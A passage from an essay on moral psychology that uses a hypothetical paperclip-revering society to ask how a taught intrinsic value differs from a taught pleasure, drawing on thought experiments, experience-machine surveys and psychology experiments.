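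The word "why" is also ambiguous, because an answer can name either a feature the person admires or a further thing she wants. If the woman says that she loves paperclips for their neat double loop, she has named a feature she admires, and she may not hope to get anything further from it. Similarly, a widow who loved her husband because he was funny wasn't using him as a means to amusement. We have reason to think that paperclips are a means only if the woman's answer names some further thing she wants.

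### Imagining the effects away

Greenberg's talk suggests a more direct test, which is to ask whether we would still value something if it caused nothing else. He asks his audience to imagine hyperinflation so severe that money buys nothing. Most people would then see their banknotes as paper, so he concludes that money is not an intrinsic value. By contrast, if somebody objected that you got no party favours out of an extraordinarily enjoyable experience, you would reply that the experience was the point.

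For paperclips, we can imagine a world with no paper to clip, in which nobody will trade anything for one. The woman would guard her warehouse as before. (So would a true miser with his worthless banknotes, as Mill's account of money leads us to expect. The hyperinflation example tells us how most people feel about money, and the test has to be run on each person separately.)

Someone doing this test can easily leave an effect in by accident. Greenberg describes a man who wonders whether he values a huge pile of gold coins for itself. He remembers that he can't use them to buy a pirate ship, but unknowingly assumes he could melt them into a statue of himself. Similarly, the woman might picture the crate on the dead moon and, without realizing it, also imagine an expedition finding it.

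Greenberg also warns against confusing an intrinsic value with something that merely gives us a warm feeling. People love watching kittens play with yarn, but they probably don't want to fill the universe with kittens playing with yarn. Asking whether someone wants more of a thing is a useful check, but it can miss things they do value for their own sake. A man may want his marriage to last for its own sake without wanting there to be more marriages.

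Greenberg's team built a questionnaire, the Intrinsic Values Test, to take people through this reasoning. He explained on Clearer Thinking that participants take a short lesson and a quiz, then consider a wide range of possible values from his 22 categories. For each one, they decide whether they don't value it, value it only for what it gets them, or value it intrinsically. If they value it intrinsically, they also rate how strongly.

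The 2018 talk reports a study that used 60 candidate values. In the American sample, 74% of people counted their own happiness as an intrinsic value, 60% counted humans being kind to each other, and 49% counted people suffering less. About a quarter did not count their own happiness, which would be surprising if everyone's chain of reasons ended in it. But Greenberg advises treating the figures with great caution, and misunderstanding could account for many of these answers.

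Tyler John, Greenberg's guest in August 2025, worried that the questionnaire might be a shallow way to find out what people care about. If he had taken it before his ethics classes, it would have recorded convictions that he gave up in those classes. He suggested that people might need a PhD to learn what they value, but admitted that he might be generalising from his own case. Greenberg agreed that people can make mistakes on the questionnaire, and claimed only that it is better than the process most people go through.

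John's objection is weaker than it first appears, because he leaves open whether he was wrong about his values as a student or had them and later changed. The questionnaire would have failed only if he was wrong about them at the time. If a citizen ticks "that paperclips exist" at eighteen and would cross it out after a year of philosophy abroad, we can't tell from her answers alone whether she was wrong about her values or they changed. It would help to know whether she gave up anything for paperclips at eighteen.

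### Moore's isolation test

Moore used a similar exercise for a different purpose. In *Principia Ethica* he asks the reader to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is simply a heap of filth. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Here he takes his advice about picturing a thing entirely alone and applies it to a whole world.

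The crate on the dead moon looks like one of Moore's worlds, so it is easy to confuse his test with Greenberg's. Greenberg wants to know whether a particular person would go on valuing the thing, so he is looking for her sincere answer. Moore wants to know whether the thing is good, so her answer matters only if she is a good judge. Suppose the woman says that a universe containing a single paperclip would be better than an empty one. Her answer is strong evidence that she values paperclips for their own sake, but not that paperclips are good, since anybody brought up on the same stories would probably say the same.

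Moore's test also gives the wrong result if we use it to find out what people value for its own sake. A collector might treasure Princess Diana's dress for itself, yet not care at all whether the same dress existed alone in a universe where Diana never lived. The test is also hard to carry out, because it is hard to picture a beautiful world without in some sense looking at it. Moore himself seems to have changed his mind about such worlds by the time of *Ethics* (1912), when he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling.

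### If nobody ever knew

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and asks whether anyone with such a ring would stay honest. We can give the woman a similar test. A crate of paperclips is rusting at the bottom of a lake, and she can save it by pressing a button that costs her a week's wages. Nobody will ever find out what she did, so if she presses it, she isn't doing it for her neighbours' approval.

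Psychologists have run similar experiments on helping people in need. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Daniel Batson and colleagues had students read notes from a lonely young woman and then gave them the chance to spend time with her. Students who felt more sympathy offered more help, even when they believed that nobody, including the woman, would know if they declined.

Keeping the choice secret rules out concern about what the neighbours think, but it doesn't rule out guilt. A girl who has absorbed the elders' scolding may press the button to avoid feeling guilty about the rusting crate. Another experiment by Batson's group, published in 1988, suggests a way to test for this motive. The researchers led participants to expect a chance to spare another person electric shocks, then told some of them that the person would not be getting any shocks after all. Participants who had felt a lot of sympathy were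 about as pleased by this news as those who had prevented the shocks themselves. If they had mainly wanted to feel that they had done their duty, we would expect them to have been less pleased.

We should also tell the woman that somebody else has already raised the crate. If she cares about the paperclips, she should be just as relieved as if she had pressed the button herself. If she is a little disappointed, some of her concern was probably for her own record as a guardian. She may still value the paperclips for their own sake, just as a musician who practises less when nobody can hear may still love music. Most people who value something for its own sake are also glad of the credit. A citizen who believes that her ancestors see everything is harder to test, because she will never believe that she is unobserved.

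### Telling a goal from a habit

Greenberg describes what he calls a value trap. A young man who associates poverty with having no autonomy takes a demanding job in finance, stays through inertia, and realises after thirty years that the job has deprived him of the autonomy he wanted. The woman who has checked the locks every night for thirty years may also be acting from inertia, and asking her wouldn't necessarily reveal it, because people readily supply reasons for their habits.

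Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test for rats, which can't give reasons. In "Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation" (1981), they trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then made each rat dislike one kind by injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it had eaten that kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets. Rats that disliked the pellet they had worked for pressed less than rats that disliked the free one.

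The rats received no pellets in the final stage, so they can't have pressed less because the lever was punishing them with a disgusting pellet. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the pellet, so they must have been pressing in order to get it. In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that this was no longer true after much longer training. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less once they disliked them, but rats that had earned about 500 pressed as much as before because pressing had become a habit.

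We can do something similar with the woman. In one case, the neighbours' praise becomes worthless to her, perhaps because she learns that they praise everybody. In a separate case, she discovers in secret that the crates are empty.

| What keeps her checking the locks | If praise becomes worthless to her | If she alone learns that the crates are empty |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | She stops | She carries on |
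| Habit | She carries on | She carries on |
| Concern for the paperclips | She carries on | She stops |

Neither change is enough on its own. If she carries on after the praise becomes worthless, she may be acting from concern or from habit, and we can distinguish these only by using the empty crates. The trial should also be short, since even a habit will fade if she keeps noticing that it is pointless.

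Thirty years of repetition may not have turned her concern into a habit. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried five times to produce this effect of long training in people and had failed each time. Rats can also be slow to act on a change in what they like. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that, after a single bout of sickness, rats kept pressing for the food until they had tasted it again. Similarly, a citizen who has lived abroad for years might not discover that she had stopped caring until she next picked up a paperclip.

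Devaluation can show whether a behaviour is driven by a goal or a habit, but not whether the goal is an end or a means. The rats were pressing the lever for the pellet, presumably because it was food. Similarly, the woman guards the locks for the sake of the paperclips, but she may still want the paperclips for the sake of something else.

### Pleasure as the hidden aim

The remaining possible ulterior motive is pleasure. In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Buscicchi (2021) takes psychological hedonism to cover both conscious and unconscious desires for pleasure. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure.

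Allowing for unconscious desires makes hedonism much harder to refute. The hedonist can agree that the woman never thinks about her own enjoyment while checking for damp, just as a man driving to a party thinks about the traffic but is still driving for the sake of the party. The hedonist can add that the elders had only pleasure and pain to work with when they taught her. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure determines how all our desires form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that he used this claim to argue that even choices that seem to go against pleasure are attempts to get it.

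Pleasure can cause a desire without being what the desire is for, as Moore pointed out in criticizing Mill. Someone who loves the sea because of happy childhood holidays there might not trade it for the mountains, even if they would feel just as happy there.

Joseph Butler gave the classic reply to psychological hedonism in a book of sermons published in 1726. He pointed out that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we have an appetite for food and not for stones. Similarly, the woman is delighted to hear that the warehouse is dry, while a visitor who hears the same news feels nothing. The obvious explanation is that she already wanted the paperclips to be safe. If her pleasure depends on that desire, the desire came first and can't simply have been a desire for the pleasure.

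Some pleasures don't depend on a prior desire. Newborn babies enjoy sugar without having wanted it, and most of us have enjoyed an unexpected smell of baking. But the news about the warehouse isn't pleasant in itself, so Butler's explanation looks right here.

In "Hedonism and Butler's Stone" (1992), the philosopher Elliott Sober found a more serious gap in Butler's argument. Suppose a man wants pleasure and believes that food will provide it, so he comes to want food, eats it and enjoys it. His desire for food came before the enjoyment, as Butler says, but he wanted the food only as a means to pleasure. So Butler shows that people want things other than pleasure, but not that they want them for their own sake.

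Sober's story is less convincing for the woman than for the hungry man. She would have to want paperclips because they please her, but they please her only because she wants them, so it isn't obvious how the wanting could have started. The hedonist can avoid this circle by supposing that the elders attached pleasure to paperclips directly, without relying on any desire. But that is the pleasure case. A person could be like that, and we can't use Butler's argument to determine whether the woman is.

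### A pill in place of paperclips

Offering a choice to a woman who was taught to value paperclips might show whether she values them for their own sake. She can take a pill that will make her believe, for the rest of her life, that a vast hoard of paperclips exists on a distant moon. The pill makes no paperclips, but she will forget taking it and feel all the satisfaction she would feel if the hoard were real. Alternatively, we will put a real hoard on the moon, but she will forget about it and go on as she is now. If she values paperclips only for the satisfaction they give her, she should gladly take the pill.

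Suppose she chooses the real hoard. The hedonist will say that the thought of the pill upset her, and that she refused it to avoid feeling upset. This is a fair point, because people often give up a large later pleasure to avoid a small immediate pain, as when they put off going to the dentist. But we can change the offer so that the pill works instantly and choosing the real hoard means having a tooth drilled first. If she still chooses the hoard, the hedonist has to suppose that some hidden distress outweighs the pain of the drill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks about the parallel dispute that this kind of reply relies on unconscious desires for which there is no proof. And if the theory would fit any choice she made, we can't learn anything about her from it.

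The pill is a small version of Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, and make you believe it was real while you floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things as well as experience doing them.

Most people say they would refuse to plug in to the experience machine. Weijers's *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2013) reports an experiment in which 66 of 79 first-year students preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard, however, suspected that people were only clinging to the life they knew, so he reversed the question. In his 2010 version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to your door on a Saturday morning, apologises, explains that your whole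 life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Some students learned nothing about their real life, some learned that in reality they were in a maximum security prison, and some that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

Weijers tried to remove the pull of the familiar altogether by asking students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the Boris question with both lives equally happy. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared a machine with an "experience pill", which changes how a person feels but not how they perceive the world. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked Americans online whether they should accept a place in a machine, telling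 one group that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

| Survey | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Plug in, or keep your present life | 16% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay plugged in, or return to a real life of an unknown kind | 46% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay plugged in, or return to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay plugged in, or return to riches in Monaco | 50% |
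| Weijers, 77 students | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland, 81 people online | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Experience machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Experience pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 140 people online | Enter a machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 people online | Enter a machine, as family and friends already have | 68% |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. As an everyday example of this bias, Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, mentions students who were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar, only about 10% of whom swapped when given the chance. But De Brigard's groups were very small and he never asked them Nozick's original question, so it is unclear how much of the difference between his results and those of other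 surveys comes from the wording. The critic Basil Smith also pointed out that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you know. The jump from 42% to 68% in the later survey suggests that relationships matter a great deal.

These surveys mostly address a different kind of hedonism from the one at issue here. Philosophers use them to argue about whether pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it, and some of the questions are explicitly about this. Weijers's students had to pick the best thing for Boris to do *for himself*. The woman might agree that the pill would be best for her and still refuse it, since she doesn't guard paperclips for her own benefit. Even if a large majority chose the machine, that would not show that people want only pleasure, because, as Rowland observes, somebody can care about living in reality and still prefer the machine to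 a miserable life outside it.

Status quo bias doesn't help the psychological hedonist much either. If people give up Monaco because they are attached to the life they have, then they are attached to something besides pleasure. People who stay out of the machine for the sake of their friends also care about something besides pleasure, because the machine would supply improved versions of those friends and the user would never notice the difference. The hedonist's best reply is probably that people fear the unknown. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) lists risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a possible influence, and a person who avoids a risky life may just be avoiding expected misery.

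Rowland's result removes much of that worry, since he told people that Boris would be equally happy and that the machine wouldn't break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that, judging by the reasons they wrote down, only one of the 73 people who chose reality would have said so. But when people give up nothing by choosing reality, a slight preference for it is enough, or even some doubt about whether pleasure is all that matters. We learn more about the woman's motives if she has to give something up for the real hoard.

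People may also not mean what they tick on a survey. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might malfunction. Smith argued that nobody filling in a survey can put themselves in the position of a person who really faces the choice. Respondents' calm and detachment may be an advantage if the surveys are about what makes a life good, but it's a serious drawback if we want to know what moves them.

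To check the woman for status quo bias, we can reverse her choice as De Brigard did. We tell her that she took the pill twenty years ago, that the hoard she has been so happy about doesn't exist, and that she can now give up her happiness for a real hoard. If she refused the pill before but wants to keep its effects now, she may have refused it just because she was attached to the familiar. If she wants the real hoard both times, it is very unlikely that she is after the satisfaction.

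### Wanting something painful

The psychological hedonist assumes that we are always drawn to things by some expected pleasure or relief. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have spent decades collecting evidence that the brain can produce desire without pleasure. They estimate how much a rat enjoys a taste from its facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter things much as human babies do. They separately measure how hard the rat will work to get that taste.

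In "The Central Amygdala Recruits Mesocorticolimbic Circuitry for Pursuit of Reward or Pain" (2020), Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge altered neurons in rats' central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, so that laser light would activate them. They then put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a painful shock when touched. Ordinary rats soon learn to avoid such a rod, but rats that received the laser stimulation when they encountered it kept going back and shocked themselves repeatedly. They also sought out signals they had learned to associate with the rod.

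An earlier experiment makes it less likely that the rats put up with the shocks because the stimulation felt wonderful. In 2014 Mike Robinson, Warlow and Berridge found that stimulating the same region made rats pursue one source of sugar and ignore an equally good one, but that rats would not work for the stimulation alone. The stimulation seems to have made what came with it more attractive without being a reward in its own right. We can't ask a rat how it felt, and a hedonist may reasonably say that a brain under a laser tells us little about ordinary motives. But a hedonist who says this is retreating from the claim that only pleasure and relief could ever draw an animal to anything.

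The rats were drawn to the rod when it, or a signal of it, was present, but the experiment doesn't show that they valued it. We have no evidence that they cared whether other rods existed elsewhere, or that they would have minded if somebody had taken this one away and erased their memory of it. The woman, by contrast, cares about a crate that she will never see. In "Free Agency" (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished wanting from valuing with the example of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath but sees nothing good in doing so.

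One could reply that Watson requires too much. People devote themselves to their children or their gardens without ever judging them to be good, and it would be odd to deny that they value them. David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) suggests a condition that doesn't require such judgements. On his view, to value something is to want to want it. An addict who wishes his craving would go away doesn't value the drug, however strong the craving is.

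Based on Lewis's condition, we can also ask the person in the implanted case, who wakes from surgery with a concern for paperclips, whether she would like it removed without pain or any other drawback. If she accepts with relief, her concern is probably something like the rats' attraction to the rod. If she refuses, she might only be afraid of another operation or enjoy having a purpose. But if she refuses because there would be one fewer person to look after the paperclips, she seems to value them for their own sake, even though the value came from surgery.

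## How a taught value differs from a taught pleasure

Both pleasures and values can be innate or learned. Babies enjoy sugar from birth, but people learn to enjoy all kinds of things, including some that hurt. Most parents care about their newborn baby for its own sake without being taught to, whereas nobody cares about paperclips until somebody teaches them to.

### Learning to enjoy a burn

Chilli irritates the mouth, and people dislike it at first. In *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (1980), Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied how so many come to like it. They interviewed people in Mexico and the United States, observed their habits and measured their reactions to chilli. Eating gradually increasing amounts in food seemed to be enough for people to develop a liking for it. In an interview for WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated*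 (2015), Rozin described a Mexican village of 1,500 people where children liked chilli from the age of four or five. None of the animals he tested preferred it.

Rozin and Schiller found that chilli eaters still feel the burn and have come to like the same sensation that puts other people off, rather than just losing some feeling in their mouths. Insight Cruises' *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, a set of Rozin's lecture slides, includes separate survey data in which 43% of people who liked chilli preferred a burn close to the limit of what they could stand. They would be unlikely to want that if they were eating chilli in spite of the burn.

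Rozin and Schiller considered several explanations and found evidence for and against each. The burn may become pleasant because it comes with good things, such as tastier food and family approval, much as Hartley thought money becomes attractive because of what it buys. Or people may enjoy chilli as they enjoy a roller coaster, because the body reacts as if in danger while the eater knows that no harm will come. If the second explanation is right, even this pleasure depends partly on what the eater believes.

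### Expensive wine

Beliefs seem to affect the pleasure of wine too. Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, gave 20 volunteers sips of red wine in a brain scanner. The volunteers thought they were tasting five wines, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle, but there were only three. The $5 wine was also labelled $45, and the $90 wine was also labelled $10. According to Stanford University's *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008), the researchers had told the volunteers that the experiment was about how sampling time affects flavour.

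The volunteers liked the same wine better when they thought it cost more. The higher price also increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tends to be more active when people say they are enjoying something. When Plassmann and colleagues repeated the tasting eight weeks later without prices, the ratings no longer rose with the price. The volunteers now liked the cheapest wine best, according to Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception*.

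The volunteers may have only said that the expensive wine tasted better, to avoid looking ignorant. The brain scans make this less likely but don't rule it out. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, told Caltech that strictly speaking the activity in that region was the only firm finding, though he found it hard to believe that the price had no effect on what people experienced. His caution seems right, because nearby parts of the brain also respond to how good people expect something to be.

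Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, ran a similar experiment with 30 people. The same wines got an average pleasantness rating of 4.19 when priced at €3 and 5.21 when priced at €18. When people tasted the wines blind a week later, the average was 5.03, so the low price had lowered the rating much more than the high price had raised it. If paperclips are like wine, elders who want children to prefer handling paperclips to handling bottle tops might do better to criticise the bottle tops than to praise the paperclips.

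### Liking by association

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing because it has appeared together with something pleasant or unpleasant. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly see an unfamiliar picture next to one they already like, such as a picture of a puppy, and then rate the unfamiliar one.

*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.582. If one class of children saw paperclips next to smiling faces and another saw only the paperclips, an effect this large would mean that the average child in the first class liked paperclips more than about 70% of the second class did. The effect was weaker after people had later seen the item without the pleasant thing it had been paired with. Results also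 varied a lot between studies, though *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and De Houwer, 2018) found the basic effect in all five of its preregistered studies, with 747 participants in total.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that conditioning works better on people who notice which things are paired. A well-known experiment from 2001 had suggested that it also works on people who don't notice. *Incidental attitude formation via the surveillance task* (2021) reports a repeat of that experiment with 1,478 adults. The effect appeared when the researchers used the original criterion to exclude people who had noticed the pairings, but not when they used any of three other criteria. So the elders probably couldn't make children like paperclips unless the children had some awareness of the pairings.

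Evaluative conditioning experiments are weaker evidence about pleasure than the chilli study, because they mostly measure how people rate things. A child who rates paperclips 7 instead of 6 may enjoy looking at them more, or she may just have a better opinion of them. Neither would mean that she wants a crate of them to exist on a lifeless moon. But the evidence from chilli, wine and ratings is together enough to reject the idea that only values can be learned. If values and pleasures differ, we have to look for the difference in what they are, and philosophers disagree about what a pleasure is.

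### Pleasure as a feeling

According to one theory, all pleasant experiences share a felt quality that makes them pleasant. Ben Bramble defended a version of this theory in "The Distinctive Feeling Theory of Pleasure" (2013). It fits what most people would say before studying philosophy, which is that pleasures feel good.

The main objection to the view that pleasure is a single feeling is that pleasures vary so much. Cold water on a hot day, the last clue of a crossword and a good cry at the end of a tragedy can all be pleasant, but it is hard to find a feeling they all share. Buscicchi calls this the heterogeneity problem. Bramble replies that the pleasant feeling runs through the whole experience rather than being in one place like an itch, so it is easy to miss when we look for it separately.

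Other philosophers compare pleasantness to loudness. A drum and a violin are each loud to some degree, and we can hear which is louder, though loudness isn't a separate sound in either. Hedonic tone, the felt pleasantness of an experience, may likewise come in degrees without being an ingredient we could pick out. Buscicchi holds a related view, that pleasure is a feeling we can't separate from the rest of the experience, and he thinks neuroscience supports the unity of pleasures. Shared brain circuits wouldn't prove a shared feeling, but the comparison with loudness greatly weakens the objection, which assumed that a common quality would have to be easy to isolate.

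A critic could still doubt that we compare pleasures by how they feel. The rival theory starts from the thought that someone who ranks the cold water above the crossword may only be noticing which experience she would rather be having.

### Pleasure as an attitude

In "The Reduction of Sensory Pleasure to Desire" (2007), Chris Heathwood argued that a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it wants, for its own sake, to be having it at that moment. On this view, a man who longed for a third slice of cake but is sick of it by the second bite gets no pleasure from the third bite, because he no longer wants the taste. A patient may want her antiseptic to sting because she thinks that means it's working, but the sting isn't a pleasure because she doesn't want it for its own sake.

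In Fred Feldman's similar theory, the attitude is being *pleased* about something instead of wanting it. A sensation is pleasant if the person is pleased to be having it for its own sake, and being pleased doesn't have to feel like anything. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, adapts Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who has had such a strong anaesthetic that he feels no sensations, yet is pleased to have survived.

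These theories easily account for the variety of pleasures, since the water, the crossword and the tragedy needn't feel alike so long as people have the same attitude to each. But they seem to get the explanation backwards. If we ask a woman in a hot bath why she wants the sensation to continue, she will probably say that it's pleasant. On Heathwood's theory, it is pleasant because she wants it to continue. Heathwood can reply that by "it's pleasant" the woman just means that she wants the sensation for how it feels, not because it is good for her back.

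A person can also want a sensation without enjoying it. Someone might be curious what a mild electric shock feels like, want to feel one for no further reason, and find it nasty. Berridge's rats, which kept returning to a rod that hurt them, are a similar case. Heathwood could reply that the curious person wants to know what the shock feels like, and that knowing this isn't a sensation. But if there are other kinds of wanting that don't bring pleasure, he has to say which kind does, and he can't define it as the kind we have towards pleasant things.

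### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

The strongest evidence for attitude theories may come from pain. People who have taken morphine sometimes say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who had developed pain asymbolia, a rare condition, after brain damage. The patients could recognise a painful stimulus but didn't pull away from it or show the usual distress.

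The attitude theorist would say that the feeling is the same as before but the patients have stopped minding it, so minding it must have been what made it unpleasant. This also fits the chilli eaters, who feel the same burn as everyone else and differ only in wanting it.

But a felt-quality theorist can say that an ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation and an unpleasant feeling, and that these patients have lost the second. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised people whose hands were in painfully hot water and suggested that the pain was more or less unpleasant. The participants' ratings of unpleasantness changed, while their ratings of intensity stayed about the same. This gives us good reason to think that a pain's unpleasantness can change separately from the sensation, but both sides can accept that, because the unpleasantness could be either a second feeling or an attitude.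 Similarly, chilli eaters who describe "the same burn" may be describing only the sensation, and the burn may now have a hedonic tone that it didn't have when they were three.

Smithies and the philosopher Eden Lin think that being pleased both is an attitude and has a feeling of its own. Smithies would say that the motorcyclist feels pleased despite having no bodily sensations, because some feelings aren't sensory. This combined view seems the most plausible of the three for pleasures like the motorcyclist's, but it is less obvious that a baby with sugar on its tongue is pleased *about* anything.

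### The woman and her cousin

Suppose the woman in the warehouse has a cousin who grew up abroad, where nobody tells stories about paperclips. As a boy he played with them at his grandmother's kitchen table while she baked, and he has loved their look and feel ever since. He keeps a bowl of them on his desk and runs his fingers through it. His love of paperclips is an example of a learned pleasure. Both cousins learned to like paperclips as children, and in an ordinary week they might do similar things, such as buying and polishing them.

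**What the attitude is about.** The woman wants there to be paperclips, while her cousin wants an experience that paperclips give him. He still thinks about the wire and how it shines when he plays with the bowl, not about himself. The woman feels pleasure too, and is delighted when the warehouse is dry. We can tell them apart by making them choose between an hour with a bowl of paperclips and the survival of the crate on the dead moon. She picks the crate, but he picks the bowl and is puzzled that anyone would do otherwise.

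**Whether it needs a belief or a story**

The cousin needs no story to enjoy the feel of smooth wire, and a baby could enjoy it without knowing what a paperclip is. The woman couldn't want there to be a crate of paperclips on a moon without some idea of paperclips and moons. She got hers from stories, though it could have come from somewhere else. But only the simplest pleasures differ from her value in this way. If the cousin has a favourite paperclip that he believes is a hundred years old, some of his enjoyment may depend on that belief, as the volunteers' enjoyment of the wine seemed to depend on the price.

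Suppose the paperclip society's most famous story is about a paperclip that held a peace treaty together in a storm, and a historian discovers that the treaty was held together by a staple. If the woman cared about paperclips only as reminders of the peace, she may lose interest in them. If the story merely introduced her to something she came to care about for itself, she may be embarrassed but still care about paperclips.

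Meanwhile, the cousin learns that his antique paperclip came from a supermarket. He may enjoy it less from now on, but there was nothing wrong with his past enjoyment. The woman can ask whether her years of guarding the warehouse were a mistake. He can't ask that about enjoying the bowl, though he might ask whether he should have spent those hours working. Her ability to doubt her value, rather than just lose it as he might lose his taste, seems to me the most important practical difference between them.

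One difference is whether a substitute would do. If someone replaced all the paperclips in the cousin's bowl with plastic imitations that looked and felt the same, he would lose nothing he wanted, unless he also cared about having real ones. Bottle tops would do as well if they gave him the same experience. But the woman would be horrified to learn that her crates contained imitations, even if she could never have detected them.

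She will accept only paperclips, while the cousin will accept anything that feels the same to him. She might still not mind if a thief took a thousand paperclips and left a thousand equally good ones, because she wants there to be paperclips. And not every pleasure will satisfy the cousin, just as someone who fancies a curry won't be content with ice cream, however nice.

**A taught value can be satisfied without the person knowing it.** If a spacecraft leaves a new crate of paperclips on the dead moon and neither cousin ever learns of it, the woman has still got something she wanted, even though she feels no satisfaction. Whether this does her any good is a separate question. The crate does nothing for her cousin, who would have to see or touch the paperclips to enjoy them.

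Bramble thinks people can have pleasures they don't notice, and the cousin may well enjoy the wire under his fingers while he is absorbed in a phone call. But even an unnoticed pleasure has to be felt, so it can't exist entirely outside a person's experience the way the crate does.

### How deep the difference goes

If pleasure is a felt quality, a taught value and a taught pleasure differ in kind. The woman's value is an attitude to something outside her, so we can ask whether it has been fulfilled or is mistaken. We can't sensibly ask this about the pleasantness of the wire, which is a feature of an experience, as loudness is a feature of a sound.

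On this theory, strictly speaking, we should compare her value with the cousin's valuing of pleasure, not with the pleasure itself. Someone can feel pleasure without valuing it. Imagine a monk whose upbringing has taught him to despise enjoyment. He eats a ripe peach and finds it delicious, but sincerely wishes that it weren't. The cousin does value pleasure, and presumably did before he ever saw a paperclip. So his afternoons at the kitchen table gave him a new way to get something he already wanted, while the stories gave the woman something new to want.

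The difference is much smaller on the attitude theories. If Heathwood is right, teaching someone a pleasure is teaching them to want something new for its own sake. When the cousin enjoys the feel of the wire, he wants to be having that sensation for its own sake, and his childhood taught him to want it, just as hers taught her to want paperclips. A child who learns to love chilli has likewise come to want a burning mouth for its own sake, which is nearly as odd as wanting a crate on a moon.

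The remaining differences between the cousins all come from what they want. He wants to have a sensation now, while she wants something that may be far away and that she may never see. Because he wants only the sensation, an imitation that gives it to him is good enough, and he can't get what he wants without experiencing it. He needs no story because he already has the sensation. A false story can't show that he was wrong about having it, though it may stop him wanting it. A parent who wants to be warm and also wants her children to be warm has two desires that differ in much the same way, and nobody thinks that only one of them is real.

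Feldman's theory narrows the gap in a different way, because people can be pleased about anything, including the state of a warehouse. When the woman hears that the warehouse is dry and is pleased for the paperclips' sake, her pleasure is about paperclips. But she can value more than she can be pleased about. She can want there to be a crate on the moon, yet she can't be pleased about the new one there because she doesn't know about it.

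Smithies holds that to feel a desire for something is to feel pleasure at the thought of having it, or displeasure at the thought of not having it. If so, the woman feels pleasure or displeasure whenever she feels her concern for paperclips. This may be true, but it doesn't support psychological hedonism, for the reason Moore gave against Mill. She also goes on valuing paperclips while she is asleep and feeling nothing.

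The attitude theories create a problem for hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself. On Heathwood's theory, the burn of a chilli is a pleasure for someone who wants it and not for someone who doesn't, although the sensation may be the same. So if the pleasure is good and the bare sensation isn't, the wanting seems to make the difference. The hedonist has to explain why wanting a burning mouth can make it good when wanting a crate of paperclips can't make the crate good. The hedonist could reply that a sensation is part of someone's life and a distant crate isn't. But that sounds like a reason why the sensation is good *for* the person, and the woman who wants the paperclips never claimed that the crate was good for her.

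Hedonists who think pleasure is a felt quality avoid this problem, because they can say the feeling is good whether or not anybody wants it. They need to give a reason to believe that, and some think the feeling itself provides one.

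## Whether pleasure shows its own worth in a way a taught value cannot

A child who touches a hot stove doesn't need to be told a story to learn that the pain is bad. The children of the paperclip society probably wouldn't have thought melting a paperclip was bad if nobody had told them stories about it. Some hedonists think this difference shows what is really worth caring about. They think people who feel pleasure or pain can tell from the feeling itself that it is good or bad, while people who value paperclips have only their upbringing to go on.

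### Goodness as a feeling

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, the realist who thinks that only pleasure is intrinsically good, gives a detailed version of this view in her book *The Feeling of Value* (2016). She calls it analytic hedonism. Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true by definition, and she thinks it is true by definition that pleasant experiences are intrinsically good. Her argument goes roughly like this:

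1. Some experiences feel good and others feel bad, and these qualities are as much a part of experience as colours and sounds.
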